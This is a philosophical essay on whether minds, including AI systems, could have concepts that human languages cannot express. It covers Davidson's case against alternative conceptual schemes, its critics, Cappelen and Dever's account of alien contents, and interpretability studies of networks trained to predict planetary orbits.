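Davidson identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. English and German speakers can therefore share a scheme. He also denied that anyone could give up language and still think, and he concluded that nobody can compare schemes from a position outside all of them.

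By this standard, Quine's predicate functor logic and standard logic belong to the same scheme, because each can be translated into the other, even if a mind that thought in one would find the other very hard to follow. Someone might reasonably want to distinguish schemes more finely. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples to his inference from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative schemes", and argues that the inference relies on an equivocation.

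The standard also leaves out agents without a language. Davidson held that a creature with no language has no thoughts, so he would have said that the feature-mapper has no scheme at all, rather than an alien one. His argument applies to artificial agents only if they produce signals that might be a language.

He first considered complete failure, where nobody can translate any significant part of one language into the other. The argument has roughly these steps:

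1. Two thinkers have completely different schemes only if their languages are completely untranslatable into each other.
2. To make sense of such a language, we need a test for being a language that doesn't depend on translation.
3. The proposed tests are that a language *organises* the world or experience, or that it *fits* them.
4. People can organise only what already has parts, and a language that organised familiar parts would be much like ours.
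5. To fit all the possible evidence is just to be true.
6. We don't understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true independently of translating them.
7. So we have no such test, and no clear idea of a completely untranslatable language.

Davidson believed that there are no untranslatable languages. A much quicker argument for this is that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity in our language is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. But Davidson refused to adopt the conclusion by decree, because it isn't obvious and needs an argument. He found some support for it in the connection between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright presents himself as believing it, and it is hard to see how we could credit him with so specific a belief if we couldn't translate his words. Davidson admitted, however, that this left the case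 obscure.

He also considered an attempt to reach an untranslatable language by small steps. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we can't translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were *translating* Plutonian. They might tell us so, but if what they told us made no sense, we would wonder whether we had understood Saturnian.

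New vocabulary doesn't prove a new scheme either. Davidson imagined himself as a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about states of the body instead of emotions and thoughts. They might obey and use the new phrases exactly as they had used the old ones. An engineer who deleted the word "cause" from a robot's vocabulary would likewise have trouble telling whether she had removed the concept.

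### Organising, fitting and being true

Organising a cupboard means arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. Someone told to organise the cupboard itself and leave the contents alone wouldn't know what to do. Davidson concluded that a language could organise the world only if the world already contained separate things, and that we could recognise this organising only if our own language picked out the same things. He said the same about experience. If it consists of events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, a language that organises them must be very like ours. A language that organised only experiences would also leave out knives, railways and mountains.

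This part of the argument assumes that we must divide up in our own way whatever the other language organises. The feature-mapper's floor has parts, but they are squares, not balls or cats. People can pick out the squares too, so Davidson would count them as common ground. But he has not shown that the common ground must consist of material bodies.

A scheme might instead *fit* experience by helping people predict what they will see and feel. Sentences and theories do this, rather than languages. In Davidson's view, a theory that agreed with every possible observation, past and future, would simply be true. Saying that it is true *because it fits the evidence* adds nothing. So an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

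To argue that this makes no sense, Davidson relied on the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a definition of truth for a language to imply, for each of its sentences, a statement like this one:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence into the language of the definition. Davidson thought this requirement captured our best idea of how we use the concept of truth. If he was right, we can't separate the idea that a language is largely true from the idea that we can translate it.

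P. M. S. Hacker discussed this appeal to Tarski in a 1996 article critical of Davidson. Everyday uses of "true" give some reason to resist the appeal. A patient who trusts her surgeon may believe that everything in his notes is true, even though they are in Hungarian and she can't read a word of them. Davidson could answer that she assumes somebody could translate the notes. She probably does, but this assumption doesn't seem to be part of what she means by "true". Tarski's requirement is a condition on defining truth for a language we can already translate, which is a different task from saying what truth would be in one we can't.

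Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, adds that languages might relate to the world in some way other than organising or fitting it. He thinks Davidson does not need his argument about complete failure of translation, because his argument about partial failure would cover that case too. If we could never find that a large part of a language was radically different from ours, we could never find that the whole of it was.

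### Radical interpretation and charity

The argument about partial failure depends on Davidson's account of how we understand a speaker. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each.) He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second is more likely. To find out what he means, you rely on what he probably believes, and vice versa.

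Davidson called the task of interpreting a speaker from scratch *radical interpretation*. The interpreter can observe that the speaker accepts a sentence as true, and in what circumstances, before she knows what it means. But she can't get any further without assuming something about his beliefs. So she assumes that he is mostly right by her own standards, and assigns each sentence truth conditions that hold when he accepts it. This is the *principle of charity*. She can still attribute mistakes to him when she can explain them, for example by bad light. Davidson held that the interpreter has to be charitable, because until she has matched many of the speaker's sentences with her own, there is nothing for him to be mistaken about.

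Her theory, like the one Tarski wanted, states truth conditions for every sentence. Goldberg explains that Tarski assumed translation in order to define truth, while Davidson assumed truth in order to arrive at translation. This creates a difficulty, because it is correct that "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if grass is green, since both halves are true, but nobody would learn from this what the Spanish sentence means.

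Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, points out that sentences whose truth changes with time and place are a great help here. "It is raining here now" is true for some speakers at some times, so a theory that linked it to the colour of grass would go wrong when the weather changed. The interpreter can work out the meanings of words from such sentences and use them to interpret other sentences. Davidson also required all the statements to follow from one fairly simple theory of the whole language.

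Quine had proposed a similar procedure, but his linguist matched sentences by the stimulation of the speaker's senses and ended with a manual that paired sentences with sentences. Davidson's interpreter looks instead to the surroundings for something that causes both the speaker's remark and her own response, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998). If rain normally leads the speaker to accept a sentence, then he believes that it is raining when he accepts it, and he can't usually be wrong. Davidson inferred that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, and that most must agree with the interpreter's. But he accepted, as Bennett notes, that the interpreter may have to choose arbitrarily whether to take "rabbit" to refer to rabbits or to their proxies.

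This procedure makes some missing concepts very hard to find. The interpreter first fits standard logic, including "there is" and "is the same as", onto the speaker's sentences. She has no theory unless this succeeds, so in any theory she produces, she will credit the speaker with the concept SOMETHING. Her choice of causes can also hide a difference between her concepts and the speaker's. If the feature-mapper beeps as a ball rolls by, she will take the ball to be the common cause of the beep and of her own remark, because she sorts the world into balls and other things.

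### When most of the language is translatable

An agent that lacks one core concept is a case of partial failure. Davidson discusses such cases only briefly, and his conclusion about them is weaker. He accepts that we can recognise a gap in another language when we can translate most of it, but he denies that we can always tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. When others think differently from us, "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us" to say which it is.

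Suppose a household robot speaks a language that its owners can mostly translate. They tell it the story of Maxi, whose mother moved his chocolate while he was out. The robot always predicts that people will look for a thing where it really is. The owners could conclude either that it lacks the concept BELIEF or that it has the concept but holds the odd opinion that everyone always knows where everything is.

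Davidson is right that the robot's prediction fits both interpretations, but his yawl example suggests a way to choose between them. The interpreter in that example preferred to attribute an unusual use of a word rather than an unlikely mistake. The robot may have watched people search the wrong cupboard hundreds of times, so the odd opinion would be a very unlikely mistake. If it lacks BELIEF, it has made some poor predictions but no mistake about beliefs. Charity is therefore a reason to prefer the interpretation that the robot lacks the concept. The owners could look for more evidence by telling the robot that Maxi didn't see his mother move the chocolate. If it changed its prediction at once, and did so in other cases too, they would have reason to return to the first interpretation and credit it with something like BELIEF. The evidence might still fit both interpretations, but scientists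 regularly choose between theories on evidence like that.

Davidson ended this discussion by claiming, more ambitiously, that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs *radically* different from ours. A single missing concept may not count as a radical difference. The robot, for example, shares its owners' views about cupboards, chocolate and most other things. OBJECT is a harder case, because Davidson thought that we can identify a gap only if the two languages pick out the same objects. But if an agent without OBJECT keeps track of places, an interpreter can use those instead, as we do when we describe the feature-mapper.

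### The asymmetry that Davidson set aside

When Davidson distinguished complete from partial failure of translation, he added in brackets that he would "neglect possible asymmetries". For missing concepts, the asymmetries matter most. The household robot's owners can translate everything it says into English, but nobody can translate "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" into the robot's language. The languages aren't *inter*translatable, so by Davidson's definition they belong to different schemes. Yet the owners can easily describe the difference in English, which can express both points of view, so they don't need a neutral framework for comparing them.

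Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, makes a similar point about scientific theories. Medieval physicists explained a thrown stone's flight by its *impetus*, which the thrower puts into the stone and which keeps it moving. In Newton's mechanics, a moving stone needs nothing to keep it moving, and nobody can define "impetus" in the theory's own terms. But English has the vocabulary of both theories, so a historian can explain in English what impetus was supposed to be and why Newton's theory has no term for it. Davidson thought it paradoxical that Kuhn used modern language to describe ideas he called untranslatable. Sankey replies that translation fails only between two specialised parts of English, and that Kuhn never claimed the old ideas were untranslatable into English as a whole.

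Children are another everyday example. A two-year-old's parents can translate her few dozen words into English, but most of their own conversation can't be translated into her language. *Schemes and Rudiments* argues that Davidson's principle that all languages are intertranslatable conflicts with any explanation of how people acquire language and how languages evolved. Davidson could avoid the conflict by restricting his principle to translation *into* the interpreter's language, but he would then concede that an interpreter can find thinkers with fewer concepts than she has.

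The translation into English may be imperfect because, in Eklund's terms, it might describe what a simpler agent represents without presenting it. Still, the case for agents with *fewer* concepts than people looks secure against Davidson's argument. It is much harder to say what evidence we could have of an agent with concepts that people lack, because we would be in the position of the household robot.

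### McGinn's dilemma and reference by description

McGinn's dilemma, that we either share an alien's concepts or can't conceive of them, concerns alien concepts of this second kind. The claim that we can't conceive of concepts we don't share needs some defence, because people can apparently refer to things they know very little about. McGinn answers that pointing at an alien doesn't amount to conceiving of its scheme. He thinks alien anatomy is different because we can see a strange body without having one like it, but we can't see a strange concept.

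McGinn's conclusion is also limited, since he allows that totally alien schemes might exist and that our words might even refer to them. He compares this to Hume's view that causal necessity is real and that people can talk about it without understanding what it is.

We can refer to something unfamiliar by describing it as well as by pointing to it. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet had to be. His description let him think about Neptune before astronomers had identified it through a telescope. Descriptions can pick out concepts too. A young child may know that her mother, an accountant, has an idea called "depreciation" that makes her write down a smaller number for the van every year. The child doesn't share the concept, but she can still refer to it, learn more about what her mother does with it, and wonder whether other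 adults have ideas that she lacks.

In the same way, an investigator could think of a robot's concept as the one it applies to these samples and not to those, and from which it concludes that a bridge is unsafe. McGinn would be right to say that she doesn't yet know what the concept is, but she knows something about it, which his dilemma doesn't allow for. He could also object that her description uses notions such as APPLY and CONCLUDE, so the robot's scheme must overlap with hers. This is also right, but it means that the dilemma rules out little, because it concerns only schemes that have nothing in common with ours. McGinn doubts whether even the word "concept" would be appropriate for those, which would leave very little to think about.

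### Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued that reality may include things no human could ever conceive. He imagined people whose mental age stays at nine throughout their lives. There are truths they could never understand, and one of them would be wrong to argue that it makes no sense to speak of such truths. Nagel then imagined beings as far above us as we are above these people, who might understand things we can't. He thought general ideas such as "exists" and "is true" let us make sense of this possibility even though we can't fill in the details. He took Davidson to deny this possibility, and called Davidson's position a form of idealism because it limits what exists to what people could think about.

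Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that Nagel has explained why the view opposed to Davidson's is natural but hasn't answered Davidson's argument from the link between truth and translation. He also offers Davidson a defence. In his example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns, and the adults explain that the other could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word of the explanation, but she can't follow it and never will. So a truth can be expressible in someone's language and still be beyond her understanding. Davidson could therefore accept that superior beings know truths that humans will never understand, as long as those truths can be translated into human languages.

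This defence works when the difficulty is complexity. It may cover much of mathematics, since people can often define advanced concepts in terms of simple ones, at great length. But it doesn't help with core concepts, which philosophers consider basic because nobody can build them from other concepts. If BELIEF is basic, no sentence in the household robot's language, however long, means that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. Nagel's superior beings might likewise have basic concepts that no sentence in our language could express.

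### Does Davidson assume verificationism?

Even if we could never tell that others think in radically different concepts, it doesn't obviously follow that they couldn't. Critics often charge that Davidson relies on *verificationism*, the principle that a claim must be checkable to have meaning, to close this gap. Stroud thought Strawson needed the same principle against the sceptic.

Davidson did hold a narrower principle of this kind. According to Goldberg, he thought a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means. This principle covers only meaning and belief, so it allows for undiscoverable facts about distant stars. Davidson's reason was that language is public, since people learn it from one another. Ludwig thinks the central question about Davidson's work is whether the fact that language is public, which is undeniable, is enough to support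 his conclusions.

The fact that a language is public seems not to be enough to support Davidson's conclusion that every language is translatable into ours. Suppose a community of robots teaches its language to each new robot by signals that every robot can observe. The language is public among the robots, but that doesn't guarantee that *people* could learn it, as Davidson's conclusion requires. If Davidson answers that a fully informed interpreter need not be human, he no longer has an argument for that conclusion.

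### Learning what we can't translate

Davidson's critics also deny that understanding requires translation. Sankey observes that bilingual people don't translate in their heads as they talk, and that a child learns her first language without having another to translate it into. In "On the Very Idea of Denying the Existence of Radically Different Conceptual Schemes" (1998), the philosopher Michael Forster argues that an adult who meets unfamiliar concepts can acquire them the way children acquire theirs.

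A defender of Davidson can reply that a learner who adds the new words to English has made the language translatable into English. Whether this reply works depends on what "English" includes. If it means English as it stands today, there may be languages that people can't translate into it but can learn. Ben, who knew only propositional logic, was in this position with first-order logic. If "English" includes everything people could learn to add, then every language that people can learn is translatable into it, but this doesn't rule out languages that people can't learn.

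Davidson declined to infer from the principle of charity that all thinkers share a core of concepts, although charity requires an interpreter to share most of a speaker's beliefs. He thought that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their all being the same. Goldberg answers that we could contrast the set of all languages with noises that aren't language, and then say that all speakers share one scheme. Even if Goldberg is right, charity requires only that *most* beliefs match, without specifying which. Any one core concept could therefore be missing, except perhaps the logical ones that the interpreter reads into the language at the start.

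An agent that lacked several concepts at once would be harder to interpret. In a series of robots, the first might lack only OUGHT, the second OUGHT and BELIEF, the third CAUSE as well, and so on. An investigator could translate most of the early robots' signals and say which English sentences have no counterpart. Further along the series, she would have fewer translated sentences to rely on, and would find it harder to tell a robot with very few concepts from one whose signals mean nothing. If she couldn't translate any of the last robot's signals, its behaviour would give her little reason to think it was saying anything, even if it was.

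## Whether a machine could mean something no human language says

Davidson would say that if nobody could translate any of a robot's signals, we would have no clear idea of what it would be for them to be a language. Cappelen and Dever think a machine's outputs could have meanings that no human language can express, which they call *alien contents*, and that people could still find reasons to treat those outputs as meaningful. Their case for alien contents relies on *metasemantics*, the account of what makes an expression or an internal state mean what it does.

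### Unfamiliar predicates and stranger maps

In the example of the town where lifespans are falling, the data-mining system finds a single factor that links some patients, birds and weather. If the factor were an unnoticed disease, people would only need a new name for it. Even if it fitted no human category, they would know what sort of meaning to look for, because the system sorts things and so its output works like a predicate, which applies to some things and not to others. They could study examples until they could sort new cases themselves, or settle for the closest human concept.

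It is hard to tell whether such a factor is beyond human language or just one nobody has thought of. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes alien content from scientific hypotheses that human researchers would be unlikely to come up with. Once someone has stated such a hypothesis, scientists can understand and test it like any other. Cappelen and Dever simply suppose that no English predicate, however complex, matches the factor. Investigators in the town could never be sure of this, because a longer English description might always succeed where shorter ones had failed.

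The map-maker that does without reference and predication doesn't even share a type of meaning with us. Its maps might also lack anything like "every" or "not". They might use an unfamiliar geometry, and the meaning of each symbol might depend on all the others, so nobody could explain the symbols one at a time. People would then have no examples to sort and no obvious place to start interpreting the maps.

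### English words without English meanings

Cappelen and Dever argue that even when a system writes in English, which seems to make it much easier to understand, its words may not have their English meanings. They raised the problem earlier, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), with a story about a woman called Lucie. Lucie's bank turns her down for a mortgage because an AI system, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 connections, but nothing in it seems to be about credit.

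The network's history is more helpful. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those human assessors had given. With different training data, the same program might have learned to guess people's politics. So what "550" means seems to depend on facts that nobody could find by looking only at the calculation.

The same is true if the system prints "Lucie is high risk". Something has to make those words mean that she is a bad credit risk, and their spelling isn't enough. Cappelen and Dever add that GPT-3's sentences might not even be true or false. Each might instead express a complicated constraint on how probable various things are. They offer this only as a possibility. It shows that we need a reason to take the sentences at face value, but not that we lack one.

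### Why radical interpretation might fail

A follower of Davidson could say that radical interpretation always produces some translation, so an interpreter would never be left with alien contents. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt this. An interpreter might see that a machine was sorting things intelligently but find that none of her own categories sorted them the same way. Or the machine might have no beliefs or desires, so the principle of charity would have nothing to apply to and interpretation couldn't start.

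Davidson could accept much of the first point, since he allowed that we can recognise gaps in translation when we can translate most of a language. An interpreter who can see which things the machine groups together already shares a good deal with it. He would also accept that radical interpretation fails for a machine without beliefs, but he would conclude that the machine means nothing. To resist that conclusion, Cappelen and Dever need another source for its meanings. They suggest that people could interpret such a machine in light of their own desires, because people built it to serve them.

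### Bridging

If we can't translate an alien content, we may be able to pair it with a human content that plays a similar role. Cappelen and Dever call this *bridging*. Sometimes the two contents are similar, or one includes part of the other. A description of a painting leaves out much of what the painting shows, but someone who hears it still learns something about the painting.

For harder cases, they turn to disagreements among philosophers about what sort of thing a meaning is. Expressivists about morality think that "murder is wrong" expresses disapproval, much as "ouch" expresses pain, and doesn't describe anything. Imagine one community whose moral language works like this and another that uses moral sentences only to state facts. Neither could translate the other's moral remarks. But any attitude that someone can express can also be reported, so the second community could interpret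 "murder is wrong" as "I disapprove of murder". This interpretation isn't a translation, because the report would be false if the speaker didn't disapprove, whereas the original sentence doesn't describe her attitude. But it would still let the two communities make a lot of sense of each other.

Their other example uses Lewis's view that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. In a community that fits this view, the content of Ann's remark "I am hungry" is the property of being hungry, which isn't true or false by itself. In another community, all contents are propositions, which are true or false. The second community can pair Ann's content with the proposition that Ann is hungry, because her ascription of hunger to herself is correct exactly when that proposition is true. Conversely, Ann can pair the proposition that Brutus stabbed Caesar with the property of living in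 a world where he did.

The pairing can lose something important. If Perry was right about the shopper with the torn sack, a community that understood the shopper's belief only as the proposition that John Perry is making a mess would know when the belief was true but might be unable to predict that he would stop.

Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing a good pairing by looking at what contents do, such as explaining actions and helping us judge whether someone is being rational. This works for rival philosophers because they live in much the same way. To apply it to machines, we would need to describe these roles in a way that is less specific to people.

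### Integration and the word "gloobish"

People might instead acquire an alien content and use it themselves, which Cappelen and Dever call *integration*. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light whenever it detects its mysterious factor. We could introduce the word "gloobish" and let the machine's output determine what the word applies to. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways to do this.

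With *semantic deference*, the word's meaning includes a reference to the machine. "Gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can stipulate this, but it achieves little. Someone who knows no Greek could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and she would understand the poem no better.

With *metasemantic deference*, the word gets its meaning from the machine, but the machine isn't part of that meaning. If the system detects feature P, "gloobish" means P. If the engineers had instead connected the light to a feature the birds lack, the birds would still have had P. They would therefore still have been gloobish if the deference is metasemantic, but not if it is semantic.

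Integration requires metasemantic deference, which Cappelen and Dever doubt is always available. Deferring to someone may involve respecting her as a person who knows more, and a machine may not know anything. Even if people can defer to a machine, deference may fix meanings only between humans. Richardson's strategy of borrowing the angels' words by stipulation faces a similar problem, because a stipulation works only if the right connection to their language is possible.

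The connection people would need in order to share a machine's meanings depends on where those meanings come from. If they come from causal interaction among speakers, people could come to share them by interacting with the machine for a while. If they come from conventions of trust and truthfulness, which Lewis thought were the basis of human languages, people might have no way to share them, since machines may be unable to take part in such conventions.

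Even if metasemantic deference succeeds, people might still be unable to recognise anything gloobish without checking the light. Experiments that teach people machine concepts aim for more, because a learner has to be able to use the concept without help.

### Alien metasemantics and the pet rock

Cappelen and Dever argue that a machine's outputs might get their meanings in a way as unfamiliar as the meanings themselves. On a widely held view, "Aristotle" refers to the man at the start of a long chain of uses of the name. They point out that this depends on how people happen to treat names. If speakers had ignored a name's history and used it for whoever best fitted their description, it would have referred to that person.

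According to Paul Grice, what an utterance means depends on what the speaker intends to communicate, so his account wouldn't apply to a machine with no intentions. Perhaps the meaning of GPT-3's "snow is white" depends instead on how Common Crawl, an archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores text from websites. Even with such an unusual source of meaning, the sentence could still have its ordinary meaning.

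Stories of this kind are easy to invent. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and takes part in no conventions. Alex replies that those are human requirements, and that rocks say things by having quartz crystals in certain places. If this reply is absurd, anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics must explain why theirs is better than Alex's.

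They answer by asking what contents are for, and they compare meaning to a recession. A society without money or banks could have a recession, because its people might barter less and slow the economy. But everyone needing a haircut couldn't be a recession, because it has nothing to do with economic growth. Similarly, if the content of an output is the condition under which it is true, whatever gives it that content must help to explain why it has that condition and not another. The position of some crystals in a rock doesn't help to explain this.

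If the alien contents have no truth conditions, this answer isn't available, so they look for a more general purpose. They imagine an obscure AI system designed to guide the world economy. Someone proposes that its outputs mean probability distributions over sets of strategies for certain games. The evidence is the games the system plays internally and with other AI systems, and how stock markets react to its outputs. This evidence may show that the outputs are related to the distributions, but not that the distributions are what the outputs *mean*.

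According to Cappelen and Dever, the point of contents is to let us assess what an agent does and how it moves from one state to another. We can judge the economic system by how well it guides the economy and how well it reorganises itself to spot new opportunities. If the best way to make sense of the system as something we can judge like this is to treat the distributions as contents, we have a reason to accept them as contents. They call this approach *meta-metasemantics*, because it explains why certain facts rather than others determine meaning. For a machine with nothing like action or reasoning, they suggest asking in turn what action and rational assessment are for, though they allow that people might eventually decide the machine has no contents.

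This standard excludes the rock, but it may be too low. A doctor can assess how well a heart pumps without supposing that its beats mean anything, but she can't call one heartbeat unreasonable given the others. We would have better reason to attribute contents to the economic system if its distributions could be unreasonable in this way, for example by ignoring games it had just lost.

It is also unclear how alien the economic system's contents are, since English has the phrase "probability distributions over sets of strategies". In Eklund's terms, English may be able to describe these contents without presenting them, because a sentence can name a distribution without having it as its content. But some expressivists think that "it will probably rain" expresses a degree of confidence instead of stating a fact. If they are right, English speakers already express something a little like the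 economic system's contents.

### Do language models inherit human meanings?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their words may mean what ours do. Sceptics reply that a model receives only strings of symbols, and the shape of a symbol doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer that these strings have histories that connect them to things in the world.

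Suppose some ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved this, while the ants haven't said anything. Luke's only information about Peano comes from a short article that made the same mistake. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel. He refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

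This is an example of *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. A model trained on the same article might be in Luke's position, but only if it belonged to the community in the relevant sense, which may require intending to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether any model belongs. They warn against demanding more of models than of young children, who can refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

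Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that models can't plausibly have them. Ostertag (2025), in *LMs and Externalism*, mentions two ways to avoid this conclusion. Models might have the intentions, or reference might not require deference to a community.

A model's words might also inherit their meanings, as the words in a photocopy do, even if the model is not a speaker. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model can get its meaning from human originals. But they think this idea has trouble with cases where a model seems to refer to something new, because no human text could have supplied that reference.

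If the inheritance view is right, "ball" in a model's output refers to balls, whatever happens inside the model. That would be a strong reason to doubt that the model's English sentences have alien contents. But the view gives no reason to doubt that there are alien contents in a language model's internal states, or in machines that never learned from human text, such as the warehouse robots with their own signals.

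Luke's case also shows that a speaker may need to know very little to refer to something, so the fact that she refers to it tells us less about her concepts. An externalist might reply that deference can supply concepts too. Hilary Putnam observed that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still uses "beech" to refer to beeches, because she defers to experts. She can presumably also wonder whether beeches grow in Norway. But she already knows that beeches are trees, and she has the concept OBJECT. A thinker with nothing like OBJECT probably couldn't get it by deferring, because deferring to others about "ball" would require some idea of a *thing* that other people call a ball.

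Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through a screen that displays text. Most people would presumably agree that Izzy can refer to Peano, which supports Mandelkern and Linzen's claim about reference. But Izzy has a human brain, and if Spelke is right about core knowledge, he was born with a system for representing objects. So his success doesn't show that text alone could give a machine the same concepts.

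### The 2025 defence of AI cognition

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue for the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires. They start from the observation that ChatGPT can tell us that Paris is the capital of France, and conclude that it must meet whatever conditions reference requires. They are much more confident of that observation than of any theory that might conflict with it, so they no longer try to prove that ChatGPT's words refer by first finding the right theory of reference.

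Someone who suspects that ChatGPT's words have alien meanings won't accept this starting point. Quine argued that a conversation can go smoothly under rival interpretations. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the same is true of conversations between people, who are still right to take one another's words at face value. That is a good reply to a general worry about interpretation, but it is less effective against someone with a specific reason to think that a machine's contents differ from ours.

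They still take alien contents seriously, but now mainly as something a system like ChatGPT might have *in addition to* familiar ones. The book reprints most of their earlier discussion, including a passage that describes familiar AI systems as having "nothing like desires", although other chapters argue that ChatGPT has desires. If those chapters are right, ChatGPT is no longer an example of a machine that radical interpretation can't be applied to, though other AI systems might be.

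The book also offers some evidence from inside a language model. Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One description linked a neuron to truth, skin or sun. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the neuron may respond to an odd combination of human concepts, or to content that isn't available to people. They don't claim that the result establishes alien content. GPT-4 may simply have described the neuron badly.

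### Extra contents and missing concepts

A machine could have alien contents, which people lack, and still have every core concept that people have. The data-mining system, for example, has one unfamiliar predicate, but this gives no reason to think that it lacks OBJECT or CAUSE.

Cappelen and Dever sometimes move too quickly from the claim that a machine has alien contents to the claim that it lacks human ones. They discuss a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids an AI system to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They are right that we couldn't give this law to a machine that lacks the concept HARM. But they infer that the problem arises for any machine with alien contents, and a machine could have many alien contents and still have HARM. On the account in their 2025 book, a language model would normally have both kinds of content.

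The map-maker is better evidence that an agent could lack a core concept, because its maps contain nothing that refers to an object or ascribes a property to one. But a human cartographer also draws maps without sentences, and still has the concept OBJECT. The example therefore supports the possibility of a mind without OBJECT only if the map-maker also *thinks* in something like its maps and has no other way to represent things. It gives little reason to expect a machine without CAUSE, since a map in any format might still record what leads to what.

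If a machine lacked a core concept, bridging might let people communicate with it. The household robot without BELIEF can't understand "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard", but its owners could tell it that Maxi will open the blue cupboard when he wants chocolate. This would be enough if the robot only had to clear the way to the right cupboard. The owners would have to add another sentence for anything else Maxi's belief might lead him to do, and they could work out what to add only because they have the concept BELIEF themselves.

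## Concepts found in trained AI systems

The household robot and the map-maker are imaginary, so their inventors could decide which concepts they lacked. A real system forms its categories during training, and researchers have to find out what they are. Researchers can't infer the categories from the training data alone, because the same data always fit more than one set of categories.

### Grue and the learner's bias

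Goodman invented "grue" to make this point. Suppose grue things are green if first observed before 2030 and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, an emerald first observed in 2031 will be blue, not green.

Goodman argued that "grue" isn't artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue and observed before 2030, or green and not observed before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which she would define as "grue if observed before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

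Goodman thought people are right to prefer "green" because they have used it in so many earlier predictions. A new network has no such history, but to learn well it must still favour some rules over others. According to the no-free-lunch theorem in computer science, no learning method does better on average than any other if the data could have come from any rule. Computer scientists call a network's preference for some rules its inductive bias, which comes from its design and from whatever it has already learned.

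### Predicting orbits without forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used inductive bias to test whether a network that predicts orbits has the concept FORCE. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of the planet and the sun and weakens with the square of the distance between them.

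Vafa and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to report the force on a planet, which should take only a few examples if the network had already been using forces. After seeing the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

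In a larger test, the network learned from thousands of simulated systems, and a second program searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The researchers did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

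*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a different arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers, in a simpler simulation with one planet at a time, and varied how many past positions the network could see. They then scored how accurately a simple formula could read various quantities off the network's internal activity, with 1 being perfect.

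| Past positions the network could see | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network with the longer view therefore seems to have used a method more like Kepler's, and the one with the shorter view a method more like Newton's. The Kepler-like method also gave better long-range predictions. Both networks learned about the same kind of world, so the difference in their categories came from their design.

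The figures leave some doubt about which quantities each network used. In this simulation, the force on a planet depends only on its position relative to the sun, so forces would be fairly easy to read from a network that stored positions well, whether or not it used forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that used forces would perform better in situations unlike its training, much as the theorem about causal models would suggest, but they didn't test this.

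FORCE isn't a core concept, since people predicted eclipses long before Newton. These studies also provide little evidence about OBJECT. Vafa and colleagues gave their network the coordinates of each planet in a fixed order, so it never had to divide the scene into bodies.

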